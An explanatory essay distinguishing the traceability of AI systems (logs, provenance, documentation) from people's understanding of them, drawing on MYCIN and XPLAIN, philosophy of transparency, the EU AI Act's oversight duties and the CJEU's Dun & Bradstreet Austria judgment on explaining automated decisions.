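# Traceability of AI systems and human understanding of their behaviour

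## What it means to trace a system and to understand it

An AI system is traceable when someone can reconstruct, from records, how its makers built it and what it has done since. People understand the system when they can explain its behaviour, predict it, say what would change it, and act accordingly. Records help people understand a system, but a system can have very good records while nobody can judge what it produces.

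*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners about how their organisations come to trust generative AI. One leads development at a company that sells crew-planning software to airlines. The researchers rate his organisation at a level where decision traces are "automatically recorded and queryable", so staff can look up how the AI arrived at an output. He still has what he calls the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Most of what the AI generates is right, but he cannot tell which outputs are wrong and has no reliable way to validate them. The records show the steps behind each output in the same form, whether the output is right or wrong.

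Much the same happened with *Kosmos* (2025), an "AI scientist" that carries out long research investigations on its own. Its developers report "complete traceability of all scientific claims", but a trace only shows where a claim came from. To find out whether the claims were accurate or reproducible, the developers had expert scientists mark a sample of statements as supported, refuted or unsure. When an expert was unsure, the developers checked whether the expert had been unable to do the analysis or the statement was malformed or insufficient. In the latter case, they clarified the statement or supplied more information, then asked again for a definite verdict.

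### Records, and what makes them a trace

The records in question are mostly of these kinds:

- A *log* is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs.
- A *provenance record* shows where data, a model or an output came from, what happened to it on the way, and who was responsible.
- *Model documentation* is written description of a model or system, such as a model card, a datasheet for a dataset, a system card or the instructions for use.

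An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An *agent trace* is the record of the agent's plans, actions, tool results and comments that a reviewer can see.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard on the software life cycle, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more things, especially where one precedes the other, as a requirement precedes the test that verifies it. Records can exist without establishing any such relationship. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that approved the release of an AI system based on evaluation results. The field that should have identified the evaluated system was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the one identifier that survived was identical for two different releases,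 so nobody could have used those records to show that the system tested was the system released. The pipeline's own checks missed the fault, which was discovered only when an outside tool read the published records.

Azarang uses *provenance* for where a thing came from, *traceability* for how things relate to one another, and *justifiability* for whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step someone took. Only a justifiability check can end in a refusal, which makes it closer to what the development lead at the crew-planning company needs, since he has to accept or reject an output. But the check is formal. It runs on published records at the moment of release and ends in a refusal when a required relationship is missing. Azarang expressly leaves aside whether the person who approved the release gave it any thought.

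### The draft European definition

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is preparing a definition of traceability for use with the EU's AI Act. Part 1 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging (prEN 18229-1:2026), defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. According to a note, this includes information on how people specified, developed, verified, validated, operated, monitored and retired the system. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and it may still change.

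A further note defines traceability more narrowly for Article 12 of the Act, which covers record-keeping. It is the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs that the system generates automatically. The account must allow a competent authority or the provider to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

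In EU law, the *provider* is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* is the body that uses it. An *overseer* here is a person assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed, and typically works for the deployer. Neither the overseer nor the deployer appears in the note, although CEN's draft elsewhere lists deployers' monitoring of the system among the purposes that logging must serve. However, a conformity check determines whether an account is sufficient, and an account can pass that check while being of little use to the overseer.

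Suppose the crew-planning software came under this rule. The logs would show that the airline was running the version on the market and using it to plan crews. They would show this whether the roster was good or bad. This is not a defect in the definition, because an authority has to enforce conformity, and separate legal duties govern what overseers must be able to understand.

### Understanding as something people can do

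Scholars disagree about what understanding is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in making AI systems intelligible to people, reports a dispute over whether an explanation must be true to provide understanding. The manifesto also distinguishes understanding why a model produced a single output from understanding the model as a whole, and suggests that the two may involve different cognitive abilities.

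Someone who has to establish whether understanding is present need not wait for the dispute to end. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that the useful course is to conceive of understanding through certain human abilities. Abilities have the great advantage that one can test them:

- **Explain.** The person says why the system produced an output, and an examiner compares the answer with what is known about the system's workings.
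- **Predict.** The person says what the system will do with a new input. Researchers call this test *forward simulation*.
- **Say what would change the output.** The person states a *counterfactual*, that is, what the system would have done had some input been different. The examiner changes the input and runs the system.
- **Act.** The person accepts the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, which is *appropriate reliance*. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is one way of failing.

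An *explanation*, on this account, is information offered to a person to show why a system behaved as it did. It is meant to help the person understand the system, but it may fail to do so. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the behaviour. A person can recite an unfaithful explanation fluently and still wrongly predict what the system will do next.

A person can also have one of these abilities without the others. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something, and treats each as ranging from shallow to deep. A planner might know that the software penalises short rest periods but not know whether to publish tonight's roster.

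Let *f*(*x*) be the right answer for a case *x*, and *g*(*x*) the system's answer. A person may know the task (*f*), the system (*g*), or the system's errors (the cases where *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)). *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) calls these the task decision boundary, the model decision boundary and model error, and finds that they cover most of the existing quantitative measures of understanding.

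The development lead's problem is model error, and the paper's main theoretical result on this is discouraging. Without assumptions about the intuitions people bring to the task, explanations may improve their grasp of *g* but cannot improve their grasp of *f* or of the errors. An explanation of the system gives information about *g*, but to notice that *g* is wrong, a person must compare it with *f*, and her knowledge of *f* has to come from elsewhere. So even a faithful explanation of every roster would help the lead find the two bad outputs only if he, or someone he can ask, already knows a good deal about rosters.

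Understanding in this sense is different from feeling that one understands. The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands more than one does, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) discusses ways of exposing it. Asking people to explain a phenomenon helps them notice how little they know. One can also reverse the usual roles and have the machine question the person, in as much detail as the situation requires. A survey that only asks users whether an explanation was clear measures whether they feel they understand, and a confident user may still fail all four tests.

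### Where other texts draw the line

Official and scholarly texts do not all keep traceability and understanding apart, and those that join them have reasons for doing so.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, list traceability and explainability separately under transparency. In the guidelines, traceability means documenting the data, the processes and the system's decisions, and explainability means that people can understand those decisions. The group separates the two because documentation has several uses: it helps people find out why a decision was wrong, supports audits, and makes decisions easier to explain, though it does not explain them by itself.

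The U.S. Department of Defense treats understanding as part of traceability. One of the five principles in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2020 release, is titled "Traceable". This principle commits the department to developing and deploying AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how developers make it and of how operators use it. This includes auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

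The Defense Innovation Board recommended the principles to the department in October 2019. In support of this one, it argued that commanders and operators can be held responsible only if they have appropriate information on a system's behaviour, relevant training and situational awareness. It compared their position with consent, which requires that a person be informed. The board's own draft of "Traceable" asked for understanding only from "technical experts", so the department's change to "relevant personnel" fits the board's argument better. The word "traceable" was chosen to align with the AI principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The United States had approved those principles in May 2019.

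Nearly all of the board's proposals for how the department might achieve traceability are records or ways of making them: datasheets, model cards, automatic probes with hypothetical cases, reviews after a deployment, and logs of who used a system and for what purpose. The board also calls for training, but in another part of the document. A programme office could therefore carry out every proposal under "Traceable" and produce excellent records that no commander understands.

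Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, also includes human understanding in his definition of traceability. He examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term, and derived software requirements from them. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), he says that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Traceability connects the records to the goals of governance "in a way that highlights human understanding" of the system's operation and of the decisions behind it. Kroll is concerned with accountability, and records that nobody can interpret are not enough to hold anyone accountable.

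Definitions of traceability this broad are hard to keep to in practice. *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (Rogers and Crisan, 2023) defines traceability as provenance, context and transparency together, where transparency concerns the ability to understand how a model arrived at its conclusions. But its conditions for calling an item traceable leave out this ability and require only a clear definition of what the item is, how and when it came about, and a lineage of how it has changed.

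Bosch and colleagues go furthest, scoring "Traceability & Comprehensibility" as one dimension with five levels, because they see knowing what the system does and being able to explain it as a single organisational competence. This is reasonable for a quick diagnosis of a company, but their third and fourth levels describe only traces, first recorded and then linked to requirements and policies. Comprehension of the system as a whole first appears at the fifth level, which none of the organisations had reached. Their interviewees also described quite different kinds of problem. At a retail bank, staff were copying AI-generated content into their work with no traceable provenance. The lead of a national digital platform feared a "loss of architectural visibility" as AI-generated components accumulated. Better record-keeping would largely solve the bank's problem but might not help with the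 platform's.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, contrasts two kinds of research. Research on decision provenance traces the inputs to a decision and the decision's effects through connected components. Research on users examines whether they understand why a system recommended an item to them, but it covers what they perceive, not where the underlying information comes from.

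From here on, traceability means only the ability to reconstruct, from records, how a system was built and what it did. Understanding is separate from traceability and always belongs to someone. The drawback of this narrow definition, which Kroll's avoids, is that an organisation can meet it with records that no one ever reads. Its advantage is that readers cannot mistake a finding that the records are complete for a finding that the overseer knows what to do with them.

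## What a complete record leaves unexplained

Better record-keeping can help when records are incomplete, but some argue that even a complete and accurate record can leave a careful reader without an understanding of the system. The record may omit the reasons for what it describes, describe the system at the wrong level for the reader's question, or be far too long to read. Opponents reply that people can understand such systems in other ways, or can justifiably trust them without understanding them.

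### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN was a medical expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections, and they designed it to explain its advice. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both specialists and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

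When MYCIN asked for a fact about a patient, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule for which it needed the fact. Typing WHY again printed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). Repeated WHYs led to whether the patient was immunosuppressed, then to whether he had received corticosteroids, and finally to a rule about bacterial meningitis. Under that rule, corticosteroids are evidence that certain bacteria, including *E. coli* (with a weight of 0.4), are causing the infection. The printouts were faithful because they came from the rules the program was executing.

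Clancey discovered how little MYCIN's rules conveyed when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but this reason appeared nowhere in the program, because MYCIN could apply the rule without it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that when he met the rule as a newcomer to the project, he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

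A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to know when to break it. Clancey points out that discoloured teeth will not kill a child but the infection might, in which case it may be right to prescribe the drug. Someone who has only the rule can predict what MYCIN will do with a six-year-old and say that it would have treated a nine-year-old differently. These are two of the usual tests of understanding, but she can pass both without knowing when to overrule the program.

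MYCIN tried its rules in the order in which people had entered them, so it often asked one question before another for no medical reason. A student could therefore not rely on the order of the questions to learn clinical reasoning.

The reasons for rules can be hard to write down. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. A justification also has no natural stopping point. The chemistry by which the drug binds to bone explains the blackened teeth, and the theory of chemical bonds explains that chemistry. How much of this to record depends on what the reader already knows and what she wants to do. By 1993 Clancey had come to see a justification as a design rationale rather than an objective account of why a rule is correct. He thought it should cite the shortcomings of the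 previous version in light of how people had used it.

William Swartout, a computer scientist then at MIT, tried to supply the missing reasons for another medical program. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to the poisonous one. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction. Swartout had to explain to her himself that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not give this reason. It could translate its code, or the trace of a particular run, into English, but Swartout (1981) observes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that the programmer uses the medical reasoning to write the code, which then works without it. Similarly, someone can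 bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder.

His system, XPLAIN, wrote the advisory program and recorded how it did so. It drew on a *domain model* of causal facts, such as that low potassium in the blood can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and on *domain principles*, which were general methods. One principle was that the program should reduce the dose whenever a patient has a finding that causes a dangerous effect the drug also causes. XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that fitted this principle, identified high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. It stored the results as a tree, with "administer digitalis" at the top and increasingly specific steps below.

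If the program asked for the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why", it now gave a medical answer. Low potassium and digitalis both make it more likely that a part of the heart other than its natural pacemaker will set the beat, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. So the program would lower the digitalis dose if potassium was low.

Stating the reasons also exposed a mistake in the old program, which had treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that myxedema would not fit the domain principle. He went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, which requires a different adjustment. The old program's traces had accurately recorded the faulty step, in which it set the reduction factor for myxedema to 0.67.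 But a reader who did not know the pharmacology could not tell that this step was wrong and the steps around it were right.

XPLAIN's remedy works only for programs built from stated reasons. Swartout also considered a system that would analyse an existing program and recover the principles behind it. He thought it would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN had, and that some of its inferences would be ambiguous. Neural networks pose a harder problem, because training sets their numerical weights and nobody decides on them one at a time, so nobody can record a reason for each one. The makers can record why they chose the data, the training objective and the tests.

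### The algorithm, the code and the run

A record can also answer a different question from the one its reader has. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that someone may know about a system:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
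- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, and her examples support this. Climate modellers often add local fixes that make a model work but have no basis in theory. As these fixes accumulate, the model may stop following the algorithm its makers would describe. In cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages. The comparison exposed coding errors that their field had not noticed, although everyone knew what the software was supposed to calculate. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried to high altitude by balloon, corrupting the data even if the algorithm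 and the code are both sound.

A log can give its reader run transparency at most. It records events during particular runs, not the code, so a reader could only guess at the algorithm by comparing many entries. It also includes only the details of a run that its designers chose to record. A flipped bit, for example, leaves no entry unless the hardware detects it.

Creel's discussion of risk scores in criminal justice shows how much a log can leave out. Some of these scores use a person's prior arrests to predict whether he will offend again. A log would correctly record the number of arrests and the resulting score. But if the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the score carries that bias, and readers need to know how the data were produced to see it. A provenance record could supply this, and documentation can describe the algorithm and map the structure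 of the code. An organisation that keeps all three kinds of record therefore gives readers much more information than one that keeps only logs.

Machine learning limits what documentation can explain. Creel notes that a learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Developers can document the first in full, but for the second they have only the weights. In a small network, someone with the weights and the input could trace every artificial neuron's response and work out the result, but she still wouldn't know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each neuron had contributed. Methods that summarise a model's internal computation are attempts to explain this.

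Tracing one run also shows little about the others. The easiest path to follow through a program may be the one where it immediately stops with an error message.

### How long a full record would be

Suppose that someone did record everything, down to the arithmetic. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts two operations per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives

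2 × 70,000,000,000 = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. Someone who read one operation per second, without sleeping, would therefore need about 4,400 years for a single token. An answer of 500 tokens would take her 2.2 million years. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these one counts only the parameters in use.)

The true figure is higher, because the model also relates each new token to those before it, a step called attention. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives the number of extra operations as about 4*LDt*, where *L* is the number of layers in the model, *D* the width of each layer and *t* the number of preceding tokens. A model of this size could plausibly have 80 layers of width 8,192, in which case each preceding token adds about 2.6 million operations. After 10,000 tokens, the extra operations for the next token would take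 another 830 years to read.

A computer can search the record quickly, but only for terms that occur in it, and the record consists of multiplications and additions. A planner who wants to know why scheduling software put a pilot on the night shift doesn't know which of these operations to look for. Someone has to condense the record for her first and decide what to leave out.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, described computations as opaque partly because they run too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that speed hardly matters, because people can check a quick, simple calculation afterwards from the logs. The real obstacles are size and complexity. Checking line by line a computer-aided proof with thousands of separate cases could take longer than a lifetime. Even a reader who had unlimited time and verified every step might not understand how the steps together produce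 the result.

In practice, a language model's log records details such as the prompt, output, model version and settings, but not the arithmetic. If the log holds enough detail, an engineer can run the model again and regenerate the arithmetic. This helps establish what happened, but the second run only gives the engineer the same output and the same 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

### Understanding through purpose and outcomes

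Joshua Kroll thinks this line of argument focuses on the wrong thing. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) calls it a category error to say that nobody can understand a computer system. People build a system for a purpose, choose one design over others, and decide that the result is fit for use. Anyone who learns what they intended and why they made those decisions understands a good deal about the system, however it works internally.

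He describes two ways of reaching such an understanding. One is to examine the design, where a reviewer asks who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they know the system meets the requirements in practice. The other is to examine inputs, outputs and outcomes, which an outsider can often measure without the designers' help.

His example of the latter is COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that an arrested person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores with later outcomes and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The cause, too, lay outside the system. As Kroll explains, the disparity follows mathematically from two facts: arrest rates in the area differed by race, and the designers required a given score to mean the same level of risk for everyone. Someone who read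 all the arithmetic behind every score would not have learned either fact.

This refutes the claim that people can understand a system only by following its internal steps. It also partly solves the problem of length, because requirements and error rates fit on a few pages. Kroll and Clancey are closer on the problem of missing reasons than they may appear. Kroll insists that disclosing source code does not by itself provide understanding, and he wants disclosure to cover how the designers reached their decisions. His later definition of traceability, which emphasises human understanding, requires much the same.

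Kroll's position is weaker where the reasons are unavailable or never existed. He acknowledges that reviewers generally lack the design information they need, and that some builders apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture. He calls deploying inadequate technology in this way malpractice, which may be the right word for the builders' conduct. But an overseer who inherits such a system is in the same position as Clancey with the tetracycline rule, and may have no expert to ask.

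The understanding Kroll asks for is also mostly of the system as a whole. He concedes that it is hard to tell why a particular advertisement reached a particular person at a particular time, but considers this less important than whether the system is valid. He is probably right for a regulator, but an overseer often has to accept or reject a single output. The development lead at the crew-planning company knows what his software is for and roughly how often it succeeds. That is a fair amount of what Kroll asks for, but it does not help the lead pick out the bad outputs.

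### Trust without insight

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that people cannot follow many of the computations in scientific computer simulations, and ask whether people may still believe the results. They start from Humphreys's notion of *essential epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque in this sense if human beings, by their nature, cannot know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. On Durán and Formanek's reading, avoiding this opacity would require a person to access and check every step of the justification in a finite time, which nobody can do for most computational science.

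Durán and Formanek answer with *computational reliabilism*, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's general theory of knowledge. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely. Durán and Formanek treat a computer simulation as the process. Researchers are justified in believing its results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even though they cannot inspect how it arrived at them.

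The reliability itself needs evidence, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of it:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation establishes that the model represents the world accurately enough for its intended use.
2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they all predict the same result.
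3. **A history of successes and failures** with earlier implementations.
4. **Expert knowledge**, which they consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's version requires the process to be reliable, but nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek need a stricter condition, because a simulation that depends on a random-number generator gives worthless results if the numbers are not random, however carefully the researchers handled the rest. So anyone who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

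In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general. The view fits how people treat medicines. At a 2022 panel summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the philosopher Boris Babic pointed out that patients take prescribed drugs without knowing how they work in the body, because they trust the regulators' procedures. An account of an AI system's parameters would be of little help to the doctors and patients who use it. According to the same summary, they often want to know that the system has been adequately tested and behaves reliably.

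Computational reliabilism is a persuasive account of when an organisation may use a system whose workings nobody can follow, but applying it takes work. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a later discussion of the theory, emphasises that those with a stake in a system cannot just assume its results are correct, because an error could have moral and legal consequences. Checking the results can be harder outside the sciences. The makers of a simulation can often compare it with measurements, but for a research summary or a crew roster there may be nothing to compare with except an expert's opinion, which was the method used for *Kosmos* and is the weakest of the four sources.

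Reliability also describes how a process performs over many cases. If a system is right in eight cases out of ten, a user has the same grounds for believing the two wrong outputs as the eight right ones. This is tolerable where errors do little harm or someone will catch them later, but much less so where a single mistake can ruin someone's life.

Evidence that a system is reliable holds only for conditions like those it came from. Clancey describes a form of meningitis, caused by the organism *Coccidioides*, that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, patients in the San Francisco Bay Area caught it without having been to the valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases, and nobody could have predicted this failure from its good record up to then. A physician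 who knew how the disease spreads could work out what had happened, because only the organism's route to the patients had changed.

Mathematics offers a purer case of correctness without understanding. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the check succeeds, the theorem holds, even if the proof is enormous and nobody can explain why it works. Readers must still trust the checker and confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. The method works because the theorem is an exact specification, and engineers can apply it to software when they can specify equally precisely what a program has to do. For most deployed AI systems, they can do this only in part. A formula can express the legal rest periods in a crew roster, but no one has a formula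 for a good roster, a correct diagnosis in every patient or a fair summary of a document. Even a precise rule may not suit the real world, which Kroll treats as a separate question from whether a system follows the rule. For example, a checker could confirm that a program never recommends tetracycline for a child under eight, and the proof would still be valid if a child that young needed the drug to survive.

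## Deciding who must understand what

Nobody has to understand everything about a system. The planner who publishes an airline's crew rosters and the inspector who reviews the software a year later need to know different things, and an explanation written for both will probably suit neither. The first step is therefore to list the people who have to respond to the system's behaviour, with the decision each person must make, the question they must be able to answer to make it, and the time they have.

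The decision a person has to make comes first, because it determines what they need to know and which records are useful. A planner deciding whether to publish tonight's roster needs to know whether this roster is wrong, and how the developers trained the scheduling model hardly matters to her. If she has ten minutes, a forty-page account of the model won't help her, even if it contains the answer.

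| Person | Decision | Question to answer | Time available | Main EU provisions (AI Act unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer during use | Accept, change or reject an output, or stop the system | Is this output wrong, or is the system facing conditions it was not made for? | Seconds to hours, until the output takes effect | Articles 13, 14 and 26 |
| Developer | Repair, release or withdraw a version | What caused this behaviour, and what else would a repair change? | Days to weeks | Articles 12, 25 and 73 |
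| Auditor or authority | Accept the system as compliant, order a correction, or impose a fine | Is this the system the provider assessed, and does it meet the requirements? | Weeks to months | Articles 11, 12 and 75a |
| Affected person | Accept the decision or contest it | Which facts about me led to this, and what would have changed it? | Until the deadline for a challenge | Article 86; GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |

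The times are typical, but the law sometimes sets a limit. Under Article 73, for instance, a provider usually has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, so its engineers may have to establish within that time whether their system was a likely cause.

The auditor's question is the easiest to answer from records, and the overseer's is the hardest because she has to recognise an error. In a small company, one person may fill two rows. A row may also be empty. If nobody at the airline can name the person who is allowed to reject a roster, the airline has no overseer, even if its documentation lists one.

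### Which duties a record can satisfy

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of certain regulated products, or are such products themselves. The others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Software that assigned pilots' shifts according to their individual behaviour or traits could also fall under Annex III.

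Records alone can satisfy some of these duties, and an inspector can check compliance with them without meeting any users. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 11 requires technical documentation from which authorities can assess compliance.

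Article 13 contains two kinds of requirements. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to interpret its output and logs. An inspector can check whether the instructions cover these items. But the instructions must also be comprehensible to deployers, and the system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. To check this, someone has to give the system and its instructions to deployers and see what they do.

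Article 14(4) is about the overseer herself. The provider must supply the system in such a way that she is able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system informs or recommends a decision that a person will take;
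- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Items (a) and (c) describe understanding much as the ability tests do. An overseer who cannot predict roughly how the system will behave will not notice unexpected performance. Items (d) and (e) require both power and judgement. An engineer can demonstrate that the stop button works, and a job description can show that the planner may press it, but neither is evidence that she will know when to. Item (b) requires less than it seems to, because a planner can define automation bias correctly and still approve every roster.

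The wording also leaves a gap, because Article 14 obliges the provider to *enable* the overseer, and a system can do that even if the overseer never learns to use it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers usually document this with job descriptions and certificates of attendance. So the provider may point to its interface and the deployer to its training course, although nobody has checked whether the planner can spot a bad roster. Neither article prescribes a test for this, so an organisation that wants to know has to devise its own.

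One of the AI Act's requirements is now weaker. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers of all AI systems to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and states that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones. They did not change Article 26, which still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent. For other systems, a company can comply by running a course, even if some of its staff learn nothing from it.

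The omnibus, however, lets the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, order companies to explain their systems as well as give access to them. During an inspection, its officials may question staff and record the answers, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that does not answer correctly or completely. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company subject to these powers needs someone on its staff who can answer questions about its systems, as well as an archive.

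The omnibus also helps companies that modify someone else's system so heavily that they legally become its provider. The original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes and give them the technical access they need for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered what an affected person is entitled to understand. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

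An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company that had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight in the score, and it argued that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score, and that the company should at least have given adequate reasons for withholding more. The ruling became final. But when CK asked the City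 Council of Vienna to enforce it, the council refused, saying that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out what exactly the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
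- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. According to the Vienna court, there were clear signs that what the company had told CK was untrue. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit standing, but according to the assessment actually used, she could not afford even €10 a month.

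The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to obtain the result. It reasoned that the GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and that they cannot use that right properly unless they first understand the reasons for the decision.

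The CJEU therefore held that a company does not meet its duty merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the calculation however complex it is. The explanation must at least enable CK to understand which of her data the company used.

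The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. To take an invented example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Unlike the formula alone, this counterfactual would let her check whether the company had the right date for her move, or argue that how long she has lived there has no bearing on a phone bill of €10.

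Counterfactuals have a weakness here because the company chooses which to report. It might tell CK that a higher income would have changed the result but not mention that a different postcode would have too. Both could be true, but only the second would alert her to possible discrimination. The judgment does not settle which variations a company must include, and the explanation also depends heavily on how the company computes them.

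The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. The judgment does not stop a company from supplying a formula along with an intelligible explanation, but without the formula and the comparison scores, CK can do little to check whether the explanation is faithful. The statement about equal weighting, for example, was short and easy to follow, but it apparently did not describe the calculation behind the refusal. The CJEU partly addressed this problem by requiring the company to explain the difference if the assessment the operator used really did differ from the one CK received. CK would still have to take the new explanation on trust unless someone with access to the records checked it against them.

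The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets provides for such a person. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person will see. An Austrian provision denied access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance.

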